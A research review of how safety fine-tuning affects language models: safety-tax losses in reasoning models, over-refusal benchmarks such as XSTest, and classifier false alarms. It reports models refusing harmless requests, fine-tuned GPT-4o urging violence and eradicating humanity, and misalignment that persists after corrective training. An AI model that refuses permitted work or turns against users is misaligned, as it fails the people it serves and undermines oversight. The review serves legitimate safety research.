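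A developer could separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more updates by training one copy of a chat model on 1,000 harm labels for 100 passes and another on 100,000 labels for one pass. Both copies would get 3,125 updates in batches of 32. The first might forget less, because its weight updates shrink once it classifies its few examples correctly. It might also memorise those examples and become a worse classifier.

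Mou and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of accumulating safety data under full fine-tuning. They divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added one group in each successive round of DPO, with no general data. Llama 3.1's MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 53.3% after the first round, 52.9% after the second and 44.7% after the third. Qwen 2.5 lost less than a point over all three. Each round added new examples, more training updates and new kinds of attack, so we can't tell which caused Llama's late drop. But a developer who saw only the 1.6-point loss after two rounds would have had no warning of the 8.2-point drop in the third.

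### What the extra examples contain

More safety examples help little if they are all similar. *DataRx* (2026) varied the proportion of safety data while fine-tuning three chat models on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. A small number of safety examples from the Aegis dataset cut the attack success rate significantly, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper's tentative explanation is that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the model learned those cases too narrowly.

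The same seems to apply to over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their models refused harmless prompts partly because the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest. Similarly, after the Manacá developers restored the general share, their model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until they gave extra weight to examples of that situation. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that a few carefully chosen safety examples worked better than a large number, which brought diminishing gains in safety and more refusals on XSTest.

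The wording of the answers matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split safe answers into a statement of refusal and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. It compared models trained on the statements, the rationales or both, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. Models trained on rationales alone refused fewer harmless requests at every size. Two datasets with the same number of harmful prompts can therefore affect a model differently.

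Researchers sometimes vary the quality and quantity of safety data together without trying to separate their effects. *MART (2023)* changed the amount of data by raising or lowering the quality score an example needed to be included. Performance didn't rise or fall consistently with quantity, but the larger sets also included lower-scoring examples.

### Has anyone varied the number of harm labels?

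None of these experiments, which varied the amount of safety data, trained a built-in safety classifier. Wang and colleagues enlarged Self-Guard's training set but didn't publish tests of the resulting models' general abilities. Cao and colleagues found that 500 Answer-Then-Check examples worked almost as well as 80,426, though their models learned to write summaries and refusals in addition to judgements.

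The results for refusals may not apply to labels. In a set of only refusals, every example teaches the model to decline. A classifier also needs harmless examples, and half of Self-Guard's training examples are tagged [harmless]. A developer could add 100,000 labels without adding any refusals. The risk with labels is a high false positive rate, which probably depends more on the balance of the two tags and the number of borderline cases than on the total number of labels.

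Training on safety labels without ordinary conversation is still risky. Self-Guard's leaderboard scores held up after training on 7,000 online comments with only 447 ordinary answers. Training on a hundred times as many comments would take about 22,000 updates at the same batch size. That is 84 times as many as in Kalajdzievski's longest run, and in the range where Luo and colleagues saw knowledge fall to the level of guessing. Training on labels may well cause less forgetting than training on headline writing, but none of these studies compared the two.

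## How much ability has safety fine-tuning cost where it was measured?

Safety fine-tuning has reduced some models' average scores on reasoning tests by two thirds and caused no measurable loss in others. Most of the direct measurements come from reasoning models, which often become less safe as they learn to reason. Developers therefore give them a round of safety training afterwards, and researchers can test the models before and after it.

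Researchers call the ability lost to safety training the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ). By this definition, a model whose score holds steady or rises has no safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes there is a loss when experiments are supposed to establish whether there is one.

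### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful requests. They made five passes through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The study compared two kinds of training answer. In DirectRefusal, a dataset made for the study, every answer contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other answers came from SafeChain, in which a DeepSeek reasoning model reasons at length about a request before declining it. *SafeChain* (2025) had presented that dataset as a way to make reasoning models safer while preserving their abilities.

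| s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

AIME and MATH500 both test competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last column covers 1,000 harmful prompts.

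Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the average reasoning score, leaving it lower than before the model had learned to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the score by 7 points and prevented only about half of the harmful answers. The 10-point drop on AIME amounts to just three of its 30 problems, but scores on the other two tests also fell.

Fine-tuning on short refusals lowered the GPQA scores of two other reasoning models by about 15 points each. With reasoned refusals, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point, but LIMO-32B lost 8 points and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

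### Why the form of the answer matters

DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests, each paired with the same one-sentence thought. The model can therefore fit the data by writing that sentence after any prompt, including an algebra problem, which would skip the reasoning that its test scores depend on. SafeChain's answers also end in refusals, but the model still reasons before answering, and its reasoning varies with the request.

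Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found an even larger loss in the 7-billion-weight version of s1.1. Full fine-tuning on short refusals reduced its average score from 57.8% to 18.5%. On GPQA it scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. Tiansheng Huang worked on both studies.

Some of this loss probably comes from refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that models fully fine-tuned on short refusals often refused ordinary programming problems. The standard testing software starts each reply with a sentence introducing a Python script, which in effect forces these models to write code and makes normal reasoning models skip their reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence from their tests. They suspect that the sentence explains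 why *SafeChain* reported unusually low programming scores before safety training and high ones after it.

Including some reasoning in the answers does not prevent the loss. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, a dataset in which the model works out what the request means, assesses whether it is harmful and then decides how to respond. The average score fell to 21.1%, almost as low as after training on short refusals.

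Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference between the training answers and what the model itself would have written. When they had the model rewrite the answers in its own words before training it on them, it scored 48.7% with DirectRefusal and 42.3% with R1-ACT, and remained about as safe. This supports their explanation, which also fits RL's Razor. But rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces 1,000 identical thoughts with varied ones, which could explain part of the improvement.

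Long reasoning may not be necessary for safety. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as long reasoning did.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters on the same task

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the DirectRefusal dataset to train three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They fully fine-tuned one copy of each model and trained another using a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. After each pass through the training data, they tested every copy on 310 harmful questions and on mathematics, science and programming.

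Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. The adapters made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests. These results appear only in charts.

The comparison may favour the adapters, because both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is high for full fine-tuning and low for an adapter. Full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵ might have done much less damage. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also left out jailbreaks, so the adapters may be less robust than they appear.

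They explain the difference with a simple linear model in place of a language model. The old task and the new one use separate directions of the input. In the new task's data, the old directions contain only weak noise that doesn't affect the correct outputs, so training gradually shrinks the weights for those directions to zero. If training runs until the weights stop changing, full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly and completely forgets the old one.

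But the forgetting can take much longer than the learning. If *s* is the strength of the new task's signal, σ the strength of the noise and η the learning rate, each step multiplies the error on the new task by 1 − 2η*s*² and the old task's weights by 1 − 2ησ². With *s* = 1, σ = 0.1 and η = 0.25, these factors are 0.5 and 0.995. After 10 steps, the error on the new task is almost gone, and the old task's weights are still at 95% of their original size. After 1,000 steps, they are below 1%. A developer who stopped early would see little forgetting.

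An adapter limits how many directions training can change. Suppose the new task needs rank *r*₀ and the adapter has a higher rank, *r*. The error on the old task is then at most about

*C*(*r* − *r*₀)/*D*,

where *C* is the error after complete forgetting and *D* measures how many directions the old ability is spread across. With three ranks to spare, the limit is 2.5% of *C* if *D* is 118.5, and 19% if *D* is 15.5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning is spread across many directions, while refusing needs only a few.

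The adapters' success with reasoning models may not carry over to the ordinary chat models that Self-Guard and LoRA-Guard were designed for. When the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning, the adapter no longer offered a good balance between safety and general ability. They suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning, though they don't measure this.

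### Useful and unsafe examples

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, studied how safety fine-tuning affects a model's performance on a task it has just learned. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on useful examples mixed with unsafe ones, then on safe examples alone. They used LoRA adapters by default, so the results don't show what full fine-tuning would do.

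The useful examples included SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset scored by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct ones. When the unsafe examples were stereotyped answers, the SQuAD score rose from 45.7% to 82.4% in the first round and fell to 75.7% after safety training. With toxic text in the mixture, it rose to 76.6% and then fell to 68.1%. Safety training undid 18% of the gain in the first case and 28% in the second.

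Zhao and colleagues measured how much less of each learned text a model could reproduce after safety training, and found that it forgot unsafe examples faster than others. After 1,000 updates on non-toxic text, the forgetting rate for toxic examples was about 60%. When the safe examples dealt with stereotypes instead, the rate for toxic examples was about 19%, close to the 21% for examples unrelated to toxicity. Safe examples apparently have to contradict the unsafe ones directly for the model to forget the unsafe ones faster. The difference also depended on model size. The smallest model they tested, with 334 million weights, forgot every kind of example at about the same rate.

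When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on the original mixture again, it immediately went back to giving stereotyped answers, so it had not really lost the unsafe behaviour. Over several cycles, it became more biased than before. The temporary loss resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found with invented people, and the lost SQuAD skill might return just as easily.

### Studies that found little or no loss

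In *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples made reasoning models much safer with almost no loss of reasoning ability. The researchers started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned about each request using a written safety policy and produced an answer. GPT-4o graded the results, and only 2,368 received full marks for safety, relevance to the policy and accuracy of reasoning. The researchers chose the final 1,000 from these for variety.

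They trained five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on this set, making five passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They measured safety as the share of harmful prompts that received a safe response, and reasoning as the average score on five tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Weights | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after |
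|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% | 34.5% | 33.2% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 70.0% | 71.2% |

Reasoning scores fell by 1.1 points on average, which may be noise. Each model answered each question once, and one AIME problem moves the five-test average by 0.7 points. MMLU-Pro is much more reliable because it has about 12,000 questions, and four of the five models improved slightly on it.

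Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, also found small losses, though they trained LoRA adapters. Training on short refusals lowered the average reasoning score of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights from 74.5% to 74.3%, and training on STAR-1 left it at 74.6%. The smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion weights, lost more, falling from 45.0% to 40.6% with short refusals. It scored 44.0% when trained on safety examples it had written itself.

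*RealSafe-R1* (2025) makes a similar claim for DeepSeek-R1's distilled models. The 8-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model scored 91.7% on MATH500 and 50.6% on AIME, compared with 90.1% and 40.5% for a model of the same size trained on SafeChain.

Over-refusal still rose in several of these models. With short refusals, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from refusing 0.8% of harmless XSTest prompts to 32.0%. The models trained on STAR-1 also over-refused, and RealSafe-R1 refused more safe prompts as well as more unsafe ones.

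### Why the results disagree

The same datasets produced very different losses in different studies:

| Training data | Study | Starting model | Method and learning rate | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | Huang and colleagues | s1.1, 32 billion | Full, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| DirectRefusal | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | LoRA, 10⁻⁵ | 74.5% | 74.3% |
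| SafeChain | Huang and colleagues | s1.1, 32 billion | Full, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| SafeChain | Wang, Tu and colleagues | DeepSeek-distilled, 7 billion | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| STAR-1 | Xie and colleagues | s1.1, 7 billion | Full, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.8% | 40.7% |
| STAR-1 | Wang, Tu and colleagues | DeepSeek-distilled, 7 billion | Full, 10⁻⁵ | 60.4% | 57.4% |

The averages cover different tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

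Differences in the learning rate and number of updates could explain much of the disagreement. Wang, Tu and colleagues used batches of 128 and made only about 40 updates. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used batches of eight, so five passes through 1,000 examples would take 625 updates, and their learning rate was five times as high. In their linear model, differences like these can change the result from almost no forgetting to almost complete forgetting.

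The starting model matters too. Huang and colleagues used the same data and settings for all three of their models, but training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek-distilled model's GPQA score by 1 point and the other two models' scores by 7 and 8. They suggest that SafeChain's answers, which came from a DeepSeek model, were already close to what the distilled model would write. STAR-1's answers came from DeepSeek-R1, and Wang, Tu and colleagues used them to train models that were also derived from DeepSeek-R1.

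*Beyond SFT* (2025) gives the same explanation for why STAR-1 affected safety differently in a DeepSeek-distilled model and in Granite, a model from another family. It also reports that supervised safety training often lowers reasoning scores, so the small loss of ability with STAR-1 may not be typical.

Another possible reason s1.1 and LIMO lost more is that they learned to reason from about a thousand examples each. Reasoning learned from so few examples may be easy to undo by fine-tuning on a thousand refusals.

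*The data* differ even between studies that both used SafeChain. Huang and colleagues took only its harmful requests, while Wang, Tu and colleagues drew 1,000 examples at random from the full set, which includes harmless requests. Those harmless examples would have acted as a small amount of replay.

The measured losses are somewhat uncertain because Xie and colleagues limited each model to 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size, probably because it often ran out of tokens. If training on STAR-1 lengthened its reasoning, the limit would exaggerate the loss. The limit can't explain the damage from training on short refusals, which should make replies shorter.

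A developer could separate these causes by training s1.1-7B on STAR-1 at both learning rates, with the same number of updates and a much higher token limit. If the lower rate removed most of the 17-point loss, the mismatch between the data and the model would matter less than Xie and colleagues believe.

### From refusals to harm labels

Like the experiments on dataset size, these scores don't measure how much ability a model would lose by learning to output a safety label, because the models mostly learned to refuse or give safe answers.

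Short refusals seem to do so much damage because they change the beginning of the reply, where the model would otherwise start to reason. Self-Guard's tag comes after the answer, so learning it shouldn't cut the reasoning short. A tag placed directly after the prompt might, if the training examples ended with the tag and the model learned to stop after one word. An ordinary chat model has no long chain of thought to lose, so its risk is probably lower than the largest losses in reasoning models suggest.

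Some of the training data included judgements of harm. R1-ACT trains the model to assess whether each request is harmful, and s1.1-7B lost 37 points after training on it. *Beyond SFT* also found that reasoning scores were far below the original after training on R2D-R1, apparently the data from *Reasoning-to-Defend*. *Reasoning-to-Defend* had reported no loss in ordinary chat models. In both datasets, the judgement is only a small part of the text that the model learns to write, so the losses can't be attributed to it.

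## How does the model's conversation change?

Safety training can change what a model refuses, how many warnings it adds and how it writes, but researchers mostly measure refusals, probably because they are easy to count.

### How XSTest measures over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, with 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others ask about violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are harmful versions with a few words changed, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. These identify models that avoid refusing harmless questions by answering everything.

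Röttger and colleagues read every answer and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. LLaMA-2-Chat gave a partial refusal when asked about killing time at the airport. It wrote that it could not promote illegal activities, then suggested ways to pass the time.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Harmful: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 70 billion, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
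| LLaMA-2-Chat, 70 billion, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Removing the system prompt cut LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of full refusals by 24 percentage points, even though its weights stayed the same. A test of how training affects refusals therefore has to use the same system prompt before and after training.

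Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models react to individual words. If "killing" appears mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the word. A model trained on harm labels could learn the same shortcut and put [harmful] after an answer about killing weeds.

The rates also depend on who or what counts the refusals. For LLaMA-2-Chat with its original prompt, human readers counted 59.6% of responses as full or partial refusals, software that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" counted 48.4%, and GPT-4 counted 36%. The software mistook an answer about a dead hamster for a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that guard models are particularly poor at detecting needless refusals, because refusing a harmless question is safe and they label it "safe".

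A bad XSTest score reveals a weakness, but Röttger and colleagues warn that a good one doesn't prove that a model handles harmless requests well. The test's questions are all short, in English and asked without any earlier conversation.

### Newer tests and current results

*OR-Bench* (2024) also combines harmless prompts with toxic ones. It notes that developers of recent models such as LLaMA-3 had replaced XSTest with private test sets, which outsiders can't check. Its results agreed with Meta's report that LLaMA-3 refused far fewer harmless prompts than earlier versions.

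Researchers now sometimes run several tests together. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) used OR-Bench, PHTest and FalseReject, and repeated its experiments three times. *AOR-Bench* (2026) extends this testing to models that accept audio. Gemini 2.5 refused an average of 66.2% of the benchmark's harmless queries, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. All the models refused less when given a written description of the background.

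Developers report much lower rates on their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and says most refusals concerned topics such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. In July 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model. A month earlier, however, it had reported that Sonnet 5 refused more harmless cybersecurity requests than Sonnet 4.6 in its programming tool, Claude Code.

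AOR-Bench consists of queries that sound harmful, and the same model would have a much lower rate on a test with more ordinary requests. These figures therefore don't mean that Gemini is hundreds of times as cautious as Claude.

Low rates are also hard to compare. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), Mistral refused 1.33% of 913 harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard set, and a safety-trained version refused 1.86%. That is 12 refusals against 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a model that refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless questions could have a true refusal rate of about 1.2% on questions of that kind. (With no refusals in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/*n*.)

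### False alarms among ordinary requests

A built-in classifier adds another source of over-refusal, because it can withhold a good answer. The share of its alarms that are false depends on its false positive rate and on how rare harmful requests are.

Suppose a chat model receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Its classifier detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

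More generally, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

π*d*/[π*d* + (1 − π)*f*].

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. This problem doesn't show up on a test set that is half harmful, where the same classifier would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% would be correct. Half of Self-Guard's training examples were harmful, so a model trained on them might also learn a far higher rate of harm than it will encounter in use.

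### False tags and changed answers

The operator can correct some false alarms without retraining the model. Self-Guard's filter could use a threshold like the one for red flag tokens, withholding an answer only when the probability of [harmful] was above, say, 0.9. This would release some harmless answers but would also let more harmful ones through.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes threshold filters that give the user either the model's original output or nothing. Such a filter can't repair an answer that training has changed, whatever its threshold.

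Suppose a chat model refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless requests before training. Afterwards it refuses 50 and the filter withholds another 30 good answers, so users fail to get an answer 80 times. Adjusting the filter's threshold can recover at most the 30 withheld answers. A new system prompt might reduce the 50 refusals, as it did for LLaMA-2-Chat, but Röttger and colleagues found such prompts crude and inconsistent. If prompting doesn't work, the developer has to retrain the model.

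A single over-refusal rate combines the two failures. Researchers need to save each answer before the filter acts and record its tag separately.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Training can also change refusals in the other direction. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2-Chat on Alpaca, the dataset that also supplied Self-Guard's harmless answers. They made one pass through the data with the officially recommended settings.

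They then tried 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The share with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Two other harmless datasets raised it to 12.1% and 18.8%. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes through the data did not necessarily. The models still performed well on harmless tasks. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse.

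Mixing in safety examples helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 of them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5's rates of the worst answers were 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still around four times the original rate.

Harmful training answers had a much larger effect. After training on 100 of them, GPT-3.5's answers to 91.8% of the instructions received the worst grade, up from 1.8%. Self-Guard's 447 harmful answers could therefore weaken its models' refusals considerably, although its models and training settings were different.

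### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others described emergent misalignment, which is surprising evidence that narrow training can have wide effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity.

Insecure code alone was not enough to cause the broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original experiment, which used 6,000 examples, and a control in which nearly the same code served as material for a security course. In the control, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The results differed because the examples implied different intentions. An assistant that slips a vulnerability into a user's program harms that user, while one that supplies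 an example for a security lesson helps.

A harm label openly identifies the danger, so training on it is more like the security course case. If the model only learns to classify online comments, the training data also contain no examples of the assistant behaving badly. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence that harm labels would make a model act against its users.

Self-Guard's harmful answers fall somewhere in between. The assistant does write phishing advice, but the user asked for it, and the assistant then labels it [harmful]. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) distinguish emergent misalignment from a reduced tendency to refuse harmful requests. Given what Qi and colleagues found, Self-Guard's data seems more likely to make the model refuse less than to cause emergent misalignment.

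Domingues and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the answers in the training data matter more than fine-tuning itself. They trained LoRA adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment in these controls stayed close to zero. Each combination had only one training run, so the results don't show how much repeated runs might differ.

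Training on harmless data can also change a model's character. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work in which training on outdated names for birds unexpectedly shifted a model's identity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten updates on harmless answers written by people. Developers therefore can't assume that training on safety labels will leave a model's character unchanged just because the labels have a good purpose.

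### Harmful text in ordinary tasks

People also ask chat models to summarise, translate or edit texts that contain harmful material. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse such tasks. Before the training, Llama 2 summarised one of their documents, which explains how to break into a building. Afterwards, it refused on the grounds that the instructions were illegal.

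In one study, researchers trained LoRA adapters for the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Llama 2 on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with between 10 and 2,000 refusals. The refusals spread to tasks that weren't in the safety data. After training on 10 examples of refusing to summarise harmful documents, Llama 2 still carried out 93.5% of requests to translate, classify or otherwise process such documents, but after 500 examples it carried out only 38%.

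Refusals also spread to harmless documents, but mainly in the older model. Fu and colleagues asked both models to summarise 100 ordinary news articles:

| Refusal examples | LLaMA, trained on summaries | LLaMA, trained on five tasks | Llama 2, trained on summaries | Llama 2, trained on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 500 | 82% | 29% | 97% | 96% |
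| 1,000 | 22% | 9% | 98% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 28% | 9% | 98% | 97% |

Refusal training greatly reduced the share of news articles that LLaMA summarised but hardly changed the share for Llama 2, so a developer can't infer the side effects on one model from tests of another.

A built-in classifier's tag can also be ambiguous. If a moderator asks for a summary of a threatening letter, the right tag depends on whether [harmful] describes the letter, the request or the summary. Training on labelled comments could teach the model to react to any harmful text in the conversation. XSTest would not detect this because its prompts contain no documents.

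### Training on the label alone

Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about toxicity labels in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*. They trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA to classify online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, once with a loss that covered both the comment and its label and once with a loss that covered only the label. They then used software to score the toxicity of the text that each model wrote.

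| Training | Toxicity of the model's own text | Classification score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.910 |
| Comment and label | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| Label only | 0.314 | 0.972 |

The classification score is the probability that the model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. When the training loss included the comments as well as the labels, LLaMA learned to recognise toxic language but also wrote more of it. Training on the labels alone produced a slightly better classifier and left the toxicity of LLaMA's writing almost unchanged.

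This supports leaving harmful answers out of Self-Guard's loss and training only on the tag. It doesn't establish how conversation would change, because this LLaMA model had no chat training and so no trained refusals or conversational manner to lose. Meng and colleagues had a larger language model judge which of two systems wrote better text, but only for models trained to avoid toxic language, not for those trained to label it. Self-Guard's refusal counts are still more relevant to a finished chat model, although its training combined tags with whole answers.

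### Changes in tone and style

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) shows how a model's style can change while its conversation score stays the same. The model was a Llama 3.1 chat model, fine-tuned to resist prompts that contain many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Fine-tuning did not significantly change its score in any category of MT-Bench, the multi-turn test that Zhang and colleagues used for reset tokens.

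In direct comparisons, language models acting as judges preferred the trained model's refusals, which responded to the particular request instead of giving a stock phrase. But they preferred the original model's ordinary answers. The trained model used fewer lists and explained less, which some users might like better, so human judges could give different results.

Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the answers a model gives. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests after fine-tuning on general instructions, but when it did answer, its responses could be more toxic than before, and one was a threat to kill someone for voting.

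Similar problems appear in current commercial models. Anthropic found that Opus 5, despite its low over-refusal rate, gave longer and more detailed answers than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. For Sonnet 5, it listed "wet blanket" responses as an exception to the model's general improvement. We can't trace these habits to a particular kind of training, but developers of built-in classifiers should look for such changes.

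### What a sufficient test would include

A sufficient test would compare the original chat model with a copy trained to write safety tags, running each with and without the tagging instruction. It would also need a control copy, trained on the same texts to write an unrelated tag, such as [long] or [short]. If the control's conversation changed as much as the safety-tagging copy's, the cause would be fine-tuning in general rather than learning to judge harm.

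Most of the prompts should be ordinary requests, including long conversations and several languages. The rest should include harmless questions that sound dangerous, their harmful counterparts, and documents with harmful passages to summarise or translate. Some prompts should closely resemble the training data, because a model can pass a standard test and still misbehave on prompts like those it was trained on. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it passed the standard test almost perfectly, but still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the system prompt mentioned coding.

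The researchers should grade refusals on more than two levels, because an ordinary refusal count would miss answers that hedge or leave out important details. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) puts such answers at grade 2 on a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that may scold the user or end the conversation. The researchers should also record the length of each answer, the number of warnings and any stray tags.

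People should then compare the two models' unfiltered answers without knowing which model wrote them, judging helpfulness and tone separately. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the margin of error on an even split is about three percentage points. The results also need to be broken down by topic, because a small overall difference could hide a large one in a particular kind of conversation, such as questions about health. Domingues and colleagues found that among pairs of models with identical overall misalignment rates, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour.

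The whole experiment needs several training runs, since two copies trained on the same data can behave differently.

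## Can all the weights be trained without these losses?

Researchers have made chat models much safer while keeping most knowledge and mathematics scores within a point of the original model's. They haven't yet shown that a model can learn safety tags without changing how it converses. They have mostly tested the remedies for forgetting on refusals and safe answers, so how well those remedies would work for tags is partly guesswork.

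### Replay

Mixing general text or conversations into the safety data takes extra computation and can dilute the safety training, as it did for Mou and colleagues.

A very small share may be enough to protect what a model learned in pre-training. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune and colleagues trained all the weights of models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, such as emails and scientific papers. They replaced between 0% and 5% of the new text with pre-training text, and found that 1% largely prevented forgetting at almost no cost to the new task. Their formula for the pre-training loss after fine-tuning is

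*L* = *L*₀ + *A* · *D*ᵝ/[(1 + *Bp*)*N*]ᵅ + *E*.

Here *L*₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, *D* the number of distinct new tokens, *N* the number of weights and *p* the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the model's size by 1 + *Bp*. For scientific papers, *B* is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times as large, which cuts the middle term to a quarter. For Wikipedia articles, 1% replay only halves the term.

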